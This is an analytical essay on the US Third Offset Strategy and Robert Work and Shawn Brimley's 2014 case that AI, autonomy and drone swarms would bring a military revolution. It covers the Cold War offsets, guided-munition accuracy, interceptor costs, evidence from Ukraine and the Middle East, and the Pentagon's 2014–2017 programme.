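# The Third Offset Strategy and Robert Work's case for AI and autonomy as a military revolution

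## Offset strategies and Andrew Marshall's idea of a military revolution

The Third Offset was an effort inside the US Department of Defense, between 2014 and 2017, to restore a military lead that China and Russia were narrowing. Its backers relied mainly on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, and wanted new operational concepts and forms of organisation to go with them. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the Secretary of Defense, announced the programme that grew into the Third Offset, but his deputy, Robert Work, drove the effort.

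*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021), a RAND Corporation study sponsored by the Pentagon's history office, traces Work's career. He served 27 years as a Marine artillery officer, commanding units from platoon to battalion, and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, and in 2009 President Obama nominated him as Under Secretary of the Navy. He left that post in 2013 to run another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). There he and a colleague, Shawn Brimley, wrote a report that forecast war between unmanned and autonomous systems and supplied most of the Third Offset's ideas. Work returned to the Pentagon as Deputy Secretary of Defense from May 2014 to July 2017.

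The word "offset" comes from Cold War defence planning. The theory of how technology changes war matters more for judging Work's case, and it comes largely from a small Pentagon office that Andrew Marshall ran for about four decades.

### The two Cold War offsets

An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's advantage by competing where one is stronger, instead of matching the opponent's strength. Work dates American use of such strategies to the Second World War. He told Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that planners estimated that beating the Axis would take more than 200 infantry divisions and about 280 air combat groups. Raising that many divisions would have left too few workers for the factories, so the government limited them to 90 and kept the air groups. The plan came close to failing during the Battle of the Bulge in 1944, when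 the US Army ran out of infantry and rushed untrained troops to the front.

President Eisenhower faced the same problem in the 1950s. The Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its main allies in Europe, and Eisenhower thought that tripling the American force would cripple the economy. So the administration armed a smaller army with battlefield nuclear weapons and threatened massive retaliation against an invasion. People now call this strategy the First Offset. It lost value as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear forces, because a threat to use nuclear weapons over a limited attack became hard to believe. The US Army also had trouble adapting to the new weapons. It reorganised its combat divisions into "Pentomic" divisions designed for a nuclear battlefield. Their doctrine relied on technology not yet in service, and their structure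 gave commanders more subordinate units than they could easily control. Gentile and colleagues note that the Army had dropped the scheme by the early 1960s.

The second case began in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union had rough nuclear parity and superior numbers in Europe. Warsaw Pact planners meant to attack in successive waves, or echelons, with the later ones advancing through any gap the first had opened. The United States planned to find the rear echelons far behind the front and destroy them with conventional weapons. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering from 1977 to 1981, wanted to see every high-value target on the battlefield, hit every target that could be seen, and destroy every target that could be hit (quoted in Colom-Piella, Peña-Ramos and Zhykharava-Salodkaya, 2018, *Identifying the Continuity Patterns in the Contemporary U.S. Defence Planning*).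 A demonstration project called Assault Breaker connected airborne sensors to missile and air units carrying guided anti-armour weapons. The effort also included stealth aircraft and a new doctrine, AirLand Battle. Under this doctrine, corps commanders would strike forces still 72 hours away, divisions would strike those 24 hours away, and battalions would fight the close battle.

In Work's telling, this offset won the conventional contest without fighting. A Soviet war game in 1979 suggested that NATO could break up an attack without nuclear weapons if the system performed as the Americans expected. The Assault Breaker tests of 1982 and 1983 then persuaded the Soviets that the system would perform that well. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, declared that accurately targeted conventional weapons could have effects close to those of tactical nuclear weapons.

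Gentile and colleagues, who are more careful about this history, call the numbered sequence "ahistorical" because nobody in Eisenhower's day spoke of a First Offset, and only a few officials, among them Carter's defence secretary Harold Brown, used the word "offset" for the second. Work took the idea from Paul Kaminski, an engineer who had led stealth development under Perry and who described both episodes in a lecture posted online in January 2014. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, told Gentile's team at RAND in 2019 that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped Work give people permission to think differently. Work's dates also conflict. He told Manea that Perry assigned the Assault Breaker task in 1976, a year before Perry took the research post, but his report with Brimley gives 1978.

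More seriously, no Warsaw Pact army ever invaded, so neither offset was tested in the war it was designed for. The 1991 Gulf War is a poor substitute because Iraq's army was far weaker than the Soviet one. Work's evidence does support a narrower claim. If Soviet planners ran war games on the American system and changed their expectations because of it, they took it seriously, which is a large part of deterrence. This does not show that they would otherwise have attacked, or that NATO would have won. The two cases show that American planners twice chose this kind of strategy and that their opponent reacted, but they are weak grounds for expecting a third attempt to succeed.

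### Guided munitions and battle networks

Guided munitions, which are bombs, shells, missiles or torpedoes that correct their own course after launch, are central to the second offset and to everything Work wrote later. *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014) begins its account with unguided weapons. For most of history, nearly everything that soldiers threw, shot or dropped missed, and it missed by more as the range grew. To compensate, an army could move closer, which was dangerous, or mass men and guns and fire in enormous quantities. Unguided warfare therefore favoured the side with more men, guns and ammunition.

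Guided weapons entered combat in 1943. German submarines fired torpedoes that homed on the sound of ships, an American homing torpedo sank its first U-boat, and German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with six radio-controlled glide bombs. These weapons were as accurate at their longest range as at their shortest, so every extra mile of range became useful. In 1945 a US patrol aircraft crippled a Japanese destroyer with a radar-guided bomb from 20 nautical miles, well outside the reach of the ship's guns. Attacks from such distances require something to find the target and point the weapon at it, because a crew cannot aim at what it cannot see.

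That something is a battle network, which Work and Brimley divide into three connected grids. A sensor grid observes friend and enemy. A command grid turns the observations into a shared picture, makes plans and sends orders. An effects grid consists of the weapons and units that act on them. (By 2018 Work was counting a fourth grid, for supply and the replacement of losses.)

Their example, the Battle of Britain in 1940, predates guided weapons. Radar stations and human spotters formed the sensor grid. Hardened operations centres, joined by radio and buried telephone cables, formed the command grid, and fighter squadrons, anti-aircraft guns, barrage balloons and electronic-warfare units made up the effects grid. Through this network, the outnumbered Royal Air Force learned where the bombers were heading and could gather its fighters there in time. But when the two sides met, massed fighters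 still shot unguided bullets at massed bombers at close range. In the interview with Manea, Work drew the lesson that information alone let the British concentrate their forces, but air combat changed fundamentally only when weapons could hit what the sensors had found.

A small calculation shows how large that change was. It is an illustration, and the formula is not Work and Brimley's, though the accuracy figures are. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half the bombs fall. Suppose that a bomb destroys its target if it lands within a distance R, and that misses scatter around the aim point in the familiar bell-shaped way, equally in all directions. The chance that one bomb succeeds is then

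1 − (1/2)^((R/CEP)²),

which comes to exactly one half when R equals the CEP, as it should. If the bombs fall independently, the chance that all n of them fail is (1/2)^(n × (R/CEP)²). Setting this to 10 per cent gives the number of bombs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit:

n ≈ 3.32 × (CEP/R)².

With R at 50 feet, the figures come out as follows.

| Bombs | CEP | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs for a 90 per cent chance |
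|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, Second World War | 3,300 ft | about 1 in 6,300 | about 14,500 |
| Unguided, Vietnam | 400 ft | about 1 in 93 | 213 |
| Gravity bombs with satellite positioning, Serbia 1999 | 90 ft | about 1 in 5 | 11 |
| Guided, Work and Brimley's projection | 5 ft | almost certain | 1 |

The number of bombs needed rises with the square of the miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore cuts the number to a quarter, and if an unguided weapon's error grows in proportion to range, doubling the range quadruples it. A guided weapon avoids that increase. Combat records broadly support this. Between February 1972 and February 1973, US aircraft dropped 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, of which 5,107 scored direct hits and another 4,000 landed within 25 feet. About 87 per cent of individual bombs thus landed within half the distance assumed in the table, in a war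 where, by the formula, an attack would have needed 213 unguided bombs.

The formula makes two assumptions, and opponents have exploited both. The first is that the attacker knows where the target is. The Serbian army hid its forces in 1999, al-Qaeda and the Taliban went into caves, and insurgents in Iraq lived among civilians. These tactics didn't depend on making American bombs less accurate. The second assumption is that nothing shoots the weapon down. Work and Brimley point out that an attacker has to fire enough weapons at a defended target to saturate its defences, and that number depends on the defender's interceptors, however accurate the weapons are. A small force with guided weapons can beat a much larger force without them, but when both sides have guided weapons, this argument no longer holds and numbers may matter again.

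### From Soviet theorists to the 20XX war games

Soviet officers were the first to develop a theory of guided weapons, although American engineers were making most of the hardware. The officers called the combination of long-range sensors, rapid command and guided weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex" and thought it amounted to a military-technical revolution. Marshall's office picked up their writings in the mid to late 1970s, according to his foreword to the 2002 public edition of the office's best-known study, Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution*. By Work's account, most American strategists recognized the revolution only after the Gulf War.

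The Office of Net Assessment, which the Pentagon set up in 1973, compared American military prospects with those of other countries and looked well ahead for threats and opportunities. Marshall led it until he retired in January 2015, after 42 years in the department according to DoD News. In a CNAS commentary (2025) protesting the office's closure, Andrew Krepinevich, who wrote the study just mentioned and is not a neutral source, put its staff at a dozen or so and its research budget at roughly $20 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the closure on 13 March 2025. The official statement printed by Small Wars Journal (2025) promised a plan to rebuild the office, but the Department of Defense (2026) still listed Net Assessment among its former and disestablished positions in August 2026.

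Marshall thought of rivalry as lasting decades, and he considered costs as well as battles. In a 1972 RAND paper, written before he took over the office, he argued that the United States should look for moves that would "induce Soviet costs to rise". An offset fits this approach because an opponent who tries to keep up must spend money in the field where its rival is strongest.

Krepinevich's study supplied the working definition of a military-technical revolution, which is a dramatic gain in military effectiveness produced by combining new technologies, new operational concepts and new organisations. A weapon alone is never enough. The Pentomic divisions illustrate this, because the Army had the bomb but could not find a workable way to organise around it. The memorandum that accompanied the original text, Krepinevich (1992), accordingly looked ahead to innovation and to experiments with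 new concepts of operation. Marshall was cautious about timing. He told a Senate committee in 1995 that the office was investigating the "hypothesis" that a revolution would transform war over the next twenty to fifty years, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* reported. In *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology after about a decade of American victories, Krepinevich still doubted that the revolution had arrived.

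A second paper from Marshall's circle, *A Concept for Theater Warfare in 2020*, dealt with the loss of the American monopoly on guided weapons and battle networks. Michael Vickers drafted it for Marshall's office in November 1993. He supposed that within two or three decades a large state would have weapons and networks roughly equal to America's, and he tried to describe a war between two such powers. The aim was to find the problems early, while there was time to study and game them.

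From 1995 to December 2000 the office sponsored a series of war games called Future Warfare 20XX, which it worked on with CSBA. The organisers left the year blank to avoid arguments about dates, though in practice players imagined a date between 2025 and 2030. The United States and its allies fought a "large peer competitor", which the organisers modelled on a rising China and equipped with weapons for keeping American ships and aircraft out of its region. The games also covered space, cyberspace and biological weapons, and unmanned vehicles with some degree of autonomy featured prominently.

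Players and observers came away with three conclusions:

- Nuclear weapons would keep conventional war limited, because neither side could risk pushing the other to the point of using them.
- Guided weapons favoured the attacker, since strikes would tend to overwhelm defences.
- Stealth, in the broad sense of not being found, would remain possible and would be central to survival.

The second and third are connected. If an enemy can probably destroy whatever it finds, each side's success depends more on hiding its own forces and finding the other's. Work and Brimley conclude that in Asia, where both sides now hold such weapons, striking first becomes more tempting.

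The games could show what a war between equals might look like, given their assumptions, but they could not show that equality was coming, because Vickers had assumed it from the start. That assumption was a forecast, and by 2014 Work and Brimley thought events had largely borne it out. They pointed to Chinese ballistic missiles that could already reach American bases across East Asia.

Work arrived at CSBA in 2001, just after the last game, and studied the series there. He also published on unmanned combat aircraft for carriers and, in 2006, spent a year in discussion with his colleague Barry Watts. Watts's history of guided weapons came out of those conversations, and much of the 2014 report draws on it. The report's title, *20YY*, is adapted from the name of the games, 20XX.

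### Three names for a revolution

Work and Brimley object to treating "military-technical revolution", "revolution in warfare" and "revolution in military affairs" as synonyms. They define a military-technical revolution as a leap in military effectiveness. A revolution in warfare, a term they borrow from the political scientist Eliot Cohen, is a period of abrupt change that overthrows the existing war-fighting regime, meaning the dominant combination of weapons, tactics and organisation. Either can happen without the other. The mass conscript armies of revolutionary France are a common example of a revolution in warfare with no technological cause.

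They are not quite consistent about the first term. In their main argument they use Krepinevich's definition, which also covers concepts and organisations. In a separate note on vocabulary they mention only gains "due to the application of new technologies or combat systems". The shorter definition is much easier to satisfy, since any sufficiently impressive weapon would qualify, so the two definitions lead to different answers about whether robots have brought a revolution.

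Work and Brimley refuse to use the term "revolution in military affairs", or RMA, which was fashionable in Washington in the 1990s. They associate it with two promises that they "categorically reject". One was that sensors and computers would lift the fog of war by giving commanders near-perfect knowledge of the battlefield. The other was that precision would make wars short, clean and nearly free of casualties. Both had official backing. *Joint Vision 2010*, a Pentagon planning document of 1996, offered the prospect of quick and decisive victories against any adversary, as Colom-Piella and colleagues describe, and the opening weeks in Afghanistan and Iraq seemed to deliver them before the insurgencies began. Work and Brimley instead take an older view, from Clausewitz by way of Watts, that war is a duel between hostile wills, full of friction and uncertainty, and they say that precision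 makes a battlefield more lethal.

Some critics reject the language of military revolution altogether. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military power whom Work and Brimley cite in an endnote, argued in 2005 that theorists of revolution had failed to identify one period of truly revolutionary change in warfare since 1918. Work and Brimley answer indirectly, saying that the manhunts in Iraq and Afghanistan involved the same contest between hiders and finders that the 20XX players had foreseen for war between great powers. That is a fair defence of the games, but it does not answer Biddle's objection, because a forecast can be right about a trend that is not a break with the past.

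Colom-Piella and colleagues object instead that the Third Offset repeated the RMA, with the United States again hearing the "siren songs of technology". The two are similar in that both centre on networks of sensors and precise weapons, and Marshall's office was behind both. But the RMA enthusiasts of the 1990s had no particular opponent in mind and expected American technology to outclass any enemy. Work started from Vickers's premise of an opponent with weapons as good as America's, against which a short or clean war was unlikely.

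## Work and Brimley's 2014 argument for a robotic age of war

On 22 January 2014, a few months before Work returned to the Pentagon, Work and Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. They took over from Vickers and the 20XX games the idea of an opponent whose guided weapons are as good as America's, and asked what would come next. Their answer rests on four trends:

1. Guided weapons and battle networks are spreading, so the American near-monopoly is ending.
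2. People and crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles keep getting more expensive, so American forces will shrink.
3. Commercial advances in computing, AI and robotics will make unmanned systems more capable, more autonomous and cheaper to use.
4. Numbers will matter again in battle, and machines will supply them because people cost too much.

Work and Brimley argue that these trends together may set off a new military-technical revolution and perhaps a wider revolution in warfare. They call the result the 20YY regime, in which unmanned and autonomous systems would be central to combat.

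Work and Brimley argue that the spread of guided weapons creates a problem, and that rising costs rule out the obvious response of buying more crewed ships and aircraft. They propose robots as the substitute. A reader can therefore accept their account of the problem and still doubt that robots would solve it.

### The end of the monopoly

Evidence for the first trend goes well beyond the Chinese missiles already mentioned. Work and Brimley cite press reports that Iran had fitted its Fateh-110 rocket with guidance accurate out to 300 kilometres, and note that Iran had passed guided weapons to Hezbollah. Paul Scharre, who led CNAS's follow-up research, drew a comparison with the machine gun in *Disruptive Change in Warfare* (2015), his testimony to a Senate committee. The Maxim gun helped Britain conquer much of Africa when its opponents had nothing like it, but at the Somme the Germans had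 machine guns too, and 20,000 British soldiers were killed in a day. By the time of *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work thought that China and Russia had very nearly reached parity in battle networks covering a whole theatre of war.

The spread of guided weapons is the best supported of the four trends, though owning missiles is easier than running a network that can find moving ships despite jamming, and outsiders can't easily judge in peacetime whether a country can do that. Work and Brimley also limit the trend's implications, since they think nuclear weapons make direct war between advanced states fairly unlikely and expect small arms and even machetes to go on killing more people than guided weapons do. The trend is therefore a good reason to expect heavier losses in American interventions, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect robotic warfare.

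### The personnel bill

Work and Brimley supported their claim about shrinking forces with figures on personnel costs. Between 2001 and 2012, compensation per active-duty service member rose 57 per cent after inflation, or 4.2 per cent a year. Personnel costs rose from 30 to 34 per cent of the Pentagon's base budget, which excludes war funding. Drawing on Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at CSBA, they warned that personnel could take 46 per cent by fiscal 2021 even if growth slowed to its historical rate of 2.6 per cent a year.

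Personnel costs came nowhere near 46 per cent of the base budget in 2021. *Troops Would See 2.7% Pay Raise Under Proposed DoD Budget* (Losey, 2021) gives a request of $167.3 billion for personnel in 2022, $5 billion more than in 2021. The 2021 figure was therefore about $162 billion, or 26 per cent of a base budget that Air & Space Forces Magazine puts at $616 billion. Harrison evidently counted more than this one budget line, most likely health care as well. CSBA's *Military Personnel* lists $34.6 billion for the military health programme in the 2018 request, which would bring the 2021 share to roughly 32 per cent. A 46 per cent share would have been about $283 billion.

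Two of the forecast's assumptions failed. Costs per service member levelled off around 2010 and fell slightly between 2013 and 2021, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Military Compensation* (2023). Daniels (2021), in *Accounting for the Costs of Military Personnel*, credits pay requests below private-sector wage growth and reforms to health care and retirement. Harrison had also assumed that Congress would keep to the spending caps it set in 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon's Cap Games Are Not Helping*. Work and Brimley mention this condition only as "flat or declining" budgets. Congress instead raised the caps and got around them with war funding, which they did not cover and which CSIS's *Analysis of the FY 2021 Defense Budget* (2020) calls a convenient loophole.

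The forecast of a smaller force has proved more accurate than the arithmetic behind it. Daniels writes that by 2021 the American military was at or near its smallest since the Second World War on almost every measure, and he attributes this partly to high personnel costs. The price of crewed platforms also contributed. Scharre told the Senate that the unit costs of ships and aircraft had been rising for decades, since well before the budget squeeze of the 2010s.

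But Daniels also reports a finding from Harrison himself that weakens the proposed remedy. Remotely piloted aircraft did not save much on personnel or operations, because the military staffed their units in essentially the same way as squadrons with pilots on board. The savings come only when one person can supervise many machines, so they depend on progress in autonomy.

### Capable machines and cheap ones

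In 2013 the Pentagon owned 10,964 unmanned aircraft and, by Work and Brimley's estimate, close to 20,000 unmanned systems of all kinds. Most were remotely controlled and did dull, dirty or dangerous jobs in support of crewed units, in places where nobody was seriously trying to shoot them down or jam them. Work and Brimley thought the use of unmanned combat systems was still in its "operational infancy".

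Work and Brimley expected commercial industry to change this. Scharre writes that the world was spending $3.8 trillion a year on information technology, roughly double all countries' military spending combined. Work and Brimley expected AI to stay confined to particular problems in the near future, with people supplying context and judgement. General-purpose AI models have since gone well past that, so their expectations for software were, if anything, too cautious.

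Work and Brimley conceded that an unmanned aircraft built to survive in defended airspace might cost as much as a crewed one, in which case any savings would have to come from training and operations. They expected laser links, protected satellites and short-range relays to make it easier to control distant machines under jamming. James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, recalls a less encouraging case in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018). From 2003 the US Army tried to build Future Combat Systems, a family of 14 crewed and uncrewed systems on a single network. A 2008 review called the network's stability and its ability to grow "an unresolved technical challenge", and the Pentagon cancelled the programme a year later.

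In Ukraine, where jamming is intense, both armies now fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. This works and is cheap, but it still requires a human pilot at the other end of a cable several miles long. Software that can finish an attack without any link would solve the problem more generally, and is closer to what Work and Brimley had in mind.

### Swarms and the price of an interceptor

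Work and Brimley argue for swarms on the grounds that numbers matter again once both sides have guided weapons. A modern bomber or warship survives by being hard to find or hit, which makes it expensive. Fleets are therefore small, and the enemy can concentrate on a few targets. Work and Brimley propose using swarms that can keep fighting after losing some of their drones. If a defence can stop 20 incoming aircraft in one raid, it will stop all of a group of ten drones, but 30 of a group of 50 will get through. An attacker that loses a fifth of its swarm keeps most of its fighting power, unlike one that loses its only bomber. The drones would also cooperate, with some jamming or acting as decoys while others send target positions to human controllers, who would authorise any lethal attack.

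The second half of the argument concerns money. To be reasonably sure of stopping one ballistic missile, a defender fires two interceptors costing $10 million to $15 million each. Work and Brimley call this "a losing proposition over the long run", and they expect swarms to make it worse. In symbols, if a defender fires k interceptors at a price p against a weapon that costs c, the ratio of the two sides' spending is

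(k × p) / c.

With k = 2, the defender spends $20 million to $30 million to counter each missile. Work and Brimley never give a value for c, the missile's cost. The defender spends 20 to 30 times as much as the attacker if the missile costs $1 million, but only two to three times as much if it costs $10 million.

The ratio also leaves out the value of whatever the missile would have hit. Spending $30 million to save a destroyer is worthwhile, but the defender can run out of interceptors. A defender with 100 of them, firing in pairs, can engage 50 missiles at a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and then has none left for the fifty-first. In a long war, stocks and production rates matter at least as much as the price of a single exchange.

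Work and Brimley hoped that lasers and electromagnetic guns, with their low cost per shot, would correct the balance. Hasik remarks that engineers have said for perhaps 50 years that both are close to a breakthrough, although he saw more promise in lasers after the Navy deployed a small one on the USS *Ponce*. If such weapons become common, they will remove much of the swarm's advantage. Distance is another obstacle, since small, cheap drones rarely fly far. Hasik writes that there are practical limits to what robots can offset unless they are permanently stationed in Eastern Europe and the western Pacific. Otherwise, they will probably have to be carried to the war by the large aircraft and ships that they were supposed to relieve.

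### Drones in Ukraine and the Middle East

The war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 is the closest thing yet to a test of Work and Brimley's argument. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. At those rates, and assuming that each drone succeeds or fails independently, a unit needs between five and eleven drones for a 90 per cent chance that at least one arrives. The simpler models cost a few hundred dollars each, so destroying a tank with them still costs far less than the tank, even if it takes several hits. This is close to what Work and Brimley predicted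 about cheap, expendable machines.

The record in the Middle East is more mixed. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them. American warships in the Red Sea fired about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 missiles, costing millions of dollars each, in about 15 months of defence against Houthi drones and missiles from Yemen. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the United States used at least 100 of its THAAD interceptors, according to press accounts. Their price falls within Work and Brimley's range. The defenders mostly protected what they meant to protect, but quickly used up scarce interceptors. These episodes support the worry about interceptor costs and stocks more than the idea that swarms simply overwhelm a good defence.

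Several scholars deny that any of this amounts to a revolution. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones were vulnerable to competent air defence and electronic warfare, did not generally make attack easier, and did not allow weak forces to beat strong ones. Stephen Biddle, whose doubts about military revolutions Work and Brimley had already addressed, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that tank losses in Ukraine were within the range seen in the world wars. He also argued that the success of offensives there had depended largely on how well each side used cover, dispersion and defence in depth.

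Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, disagreed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. He argued that cheap guidance means militaries no longer have to choose between precision and numbers, and he called the result "precise mass". Work and Brimley thank Horowitz for his comments on their drafts.

The disagreement is partly about timing, because Biddle and Calcara wrote before small drones became the main cause of Russian equipment losses. The later figures make it hard to argue that drones are marginal. But Biddle asks whether a weapon changes who wins and how, which can't be determined from its share of losses. Artillery caused most of the casualties on the Western Front in the First World War, yet the front hardly moved for years. Ukraine arguably meets Krepinevich's definition of a military-technical revolution, which requires new organisations as well as new weapons,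 because in 2024 it created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. The evidence for a revolution in warfare is weaker. Infantry still hold the ground, humans still pilot most drones, and neither army's drones have given it a decisive advantage for long.

### From "may" to "when"

Early in the report, Work and Brimley say that the four trends "may spark" a revolution, and they call this a hypothesis. Twenty-one pages later, they are convinced that the change is "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when". The executive summary calls the transition "inevitable", but the closing chapter returns to "could spark". *Time to Get Ready for War in the Robotic Age*, Brimley and Scharre's newspaper-length version for Defense One, says without qualification that the "robotics revolution will happen."

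Between the cautious passage and the confident one, Work and Brimley mostly survey technologies, from 3D printing to high-density batteries. They make a good case that machines will be able to do more. They say much less about whether armed forces will reorganise around those machines, though the report's main definition of a revolution also requires that reorganisation.

The claim gave no year, which made it harder to check. Scharre pointed out that the aircraft carrier whose keel the Navy laid in 2015 would serve until 2070. A forecast of change at some point in the next several decades is still useful for deciding whether to build such a ship, though it is less useful for deciding which programme to cut this year.

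Parts of the argument can still fail. The personnel forecast, which had a specific date, was wrong. Cheap, reliable lasers would undo much of the case for mass. In an endnote, Work and Brimley observe that a military-technical revolution often becomes clear in a defining battle, as they think the guided-weapons revolution did in the Gulf War of 1991. A series of large wars with many robots but no such battle would therefore count against their argument, and the war in Ukraine has not yet produced one.

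### Whether the United States would gain

None of the four trends implies that the United States would gain an advantage, and many of Work and Brimley's predictions suggest that it might not. They expect robotic weapons to spread faster than guided munitions did, because commercial firms bear the development costs. They expect rivals to reach rough parity, or to believe that they have, and they expect surprises, because a country can hide tests of robots more easily than tests of crewed aircraft. Small, rich states such as Singapore and Qatar might field forces out of proportion to their populations, and Brimley and Scharre add that armed groups might too. Some of this would help the United States, because its allies Japan and South Korea are strong in robotics. But Work and Brimley also fear that other countries will outpace a "slow-moving U.S. defense bureaucracy". They show why the United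 States would want to lead in this kind of war, but largely assume that it can.

Hasik disputes that assumption. He argues that a real offset would concentrate on fields where the United States excels and China cannot follow, and he doubts that AI and autonomy qualify. American software firms have been highly competitive for decades, but the best work in both fields is commercial, and China is part of the same world economy. He adds that China could be the one to gain if cheap, smart weapons become widely available, because American expeditions depend on ports, supply dumps, cargo ships, large airbases and carriers, all of which are concentrated targets for such weapons. He compares this to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made every other battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own, and gave Germany some hope of catching up.

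Work had conceded a good deal of this before Hasik wrote. Breaking Defense's *Adversaries Will Copy 'Offset Strategy' Quickly* reported that he was lowering expectations four days after the Third Offset's launch. In his April 2016 Brussels speech, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he described a world of "fast followers" in which the United States and NATO would have to be "fast leaders". He told Eliason that adding autonomy would not bring another 40 years of superiority. He preferred a comparison with the years between the world wars, when every major power could get tanks, aircraft and radios, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. America's edge would therefore have to come from its people, operational concepts and organisation.

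This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The advantage is now supposed to come from better officers and institutions using AI, rather than from AI itself. The evidence that America's officers and institutions are better, and will stay so, is thin. At a CNAS conference that Breaking Defense covered, Work claimed a "marked advantage as we start" in people but declined to promise that it would last. The interwar comparison is also awkward for him, because Nazi Germany combined tanks, radios and aircraft best, and two democracies with much the same equipment were its victims.

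The remaining difficulty is crisis stability, the ability of rivals in a confrontation to avoid war. Over decades, crews of ships and aircraft have developed habits that help them read each other's behaviour, but nobody has such habits for robots. Work and Brimley give the example of September 2013, when a Chinese drone flew towards the disputed Senkaku Islands and Japan sent up F-15 fighters. Hasik adds that faster machine decisions could make a pre-emptive strike more likely to succeed, and so more tempting. However, one incident suggests that using unmanned aircraft can also limit escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

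In Brussels, Work said that the shrinking American lead was weakening deterrence and making crises less stable, so restoring the lead would make war less likely. That could be true if the lead lasted, but his own account of fast followers suggests a series of short leads, each of which might tempt the leading side to act before it loses its advantage.

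## The Pentagon programme and human-machine teaming, 2014 to 2017

Work's argument became Pentagon policy on 15 November 2014, when Hagel sent senior officials a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative and putting Work in charge of it. In a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, Hagel said he expected the initiative to develop into a third offset strategy. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) prints the memo's six points, which call for a long-range research programme, more war games, new operational concepts, a review of how the department trains leaders, the involvement of more of the department's offices, and more efficient business practices.

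None of the six points names a technology, but in the speech Hagel listed robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing such as 3D printing. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) pointed out that he left out cyber weapons, electronic warfare, hypersonic missiles and undersea warfare. Ben FitzGerald, a former colleague of Work's at CNAS, wondered whether the initiative would replace the next crewed fighter with unmanned aircraft or merely add a few versions of the Switchblade, a small attack drone.

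Work and his aides had drawn up their own plan in June 2014. Like the memo, it covered technology, concepts and war games, but it also recommended treating China and Russia as competitors, a term the White House still avoided. The plan also dealt with secrecy, since the Pentagon would have to show some new weapons to deter adversaries and hide others for use in a war.

### Committees, workshops and money

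Work steered the programme through two committees, which Gentile and colleagues describe from interviews with their members. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together 15 to 20 senior people from the four services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies every quarter. It pressed them to work on the same problems and supervised three demonstration projects. One used AI to search satellite images for signs of North Korean missiles, another set up a joint military and intelligence centre for protecting satellites, and the third, Project Maven, analysed drone video. The second committee, the "Breakfast Club", consisted mostly of colonels, lieutenant colonels and their civilian equivalents, who met twice a month at 8.30 in the morning to draft papers and prepare the panel's agenda.

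Many of these people doubted the idea. Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, recalled that about a third of the Breakfast Club believed in it at first, a third came because their superiors had ordered them to, and a third were sceptical but curious. The services feared that new technology would cost them brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who took part, defended the Navy by saying that it had to maintain its existing fleet, which left little for redesigning the fleet unless the Navy gave up some missions. Work did not want to force that choice. He told the same forum in November 2015 that cutting the size of the force was the last thing he wanted to do, according to the transcript published as the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*.

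Three organisations looked for technology on different timescales. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Ashton Carter founded in 2012 while he was deputy secretary, found new uses for weapons the military already owned. Its best-known project gave the SM-6, an air-defence missile, the ability to attack ships. The office's budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. As secretary, Carter later created the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, which had an office in Silicon Valley and offered contracts in about 60 days to companies that normally avoided Pentagon business. When Navy SEALs wanted to protect the first person through a door, DIUx found five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who, under a $1.5 million contract, built a small drone that could enter a room, map it and locate the people inside. Raj Shah, who ran DIUx from 2016, thought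 the gadgets mattered less than proving to the department that it could buy things this way.

The Pentagon's long-term planning came from the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, named after the 1973 study that preceded the second offset. Stephen Welby, the Pentagon's research chief, led the new study, which was classified, in 2015. His team reviewed hundreds of proposals from companies and universities for technologies that could matter against a near-equal opponent around 2030.

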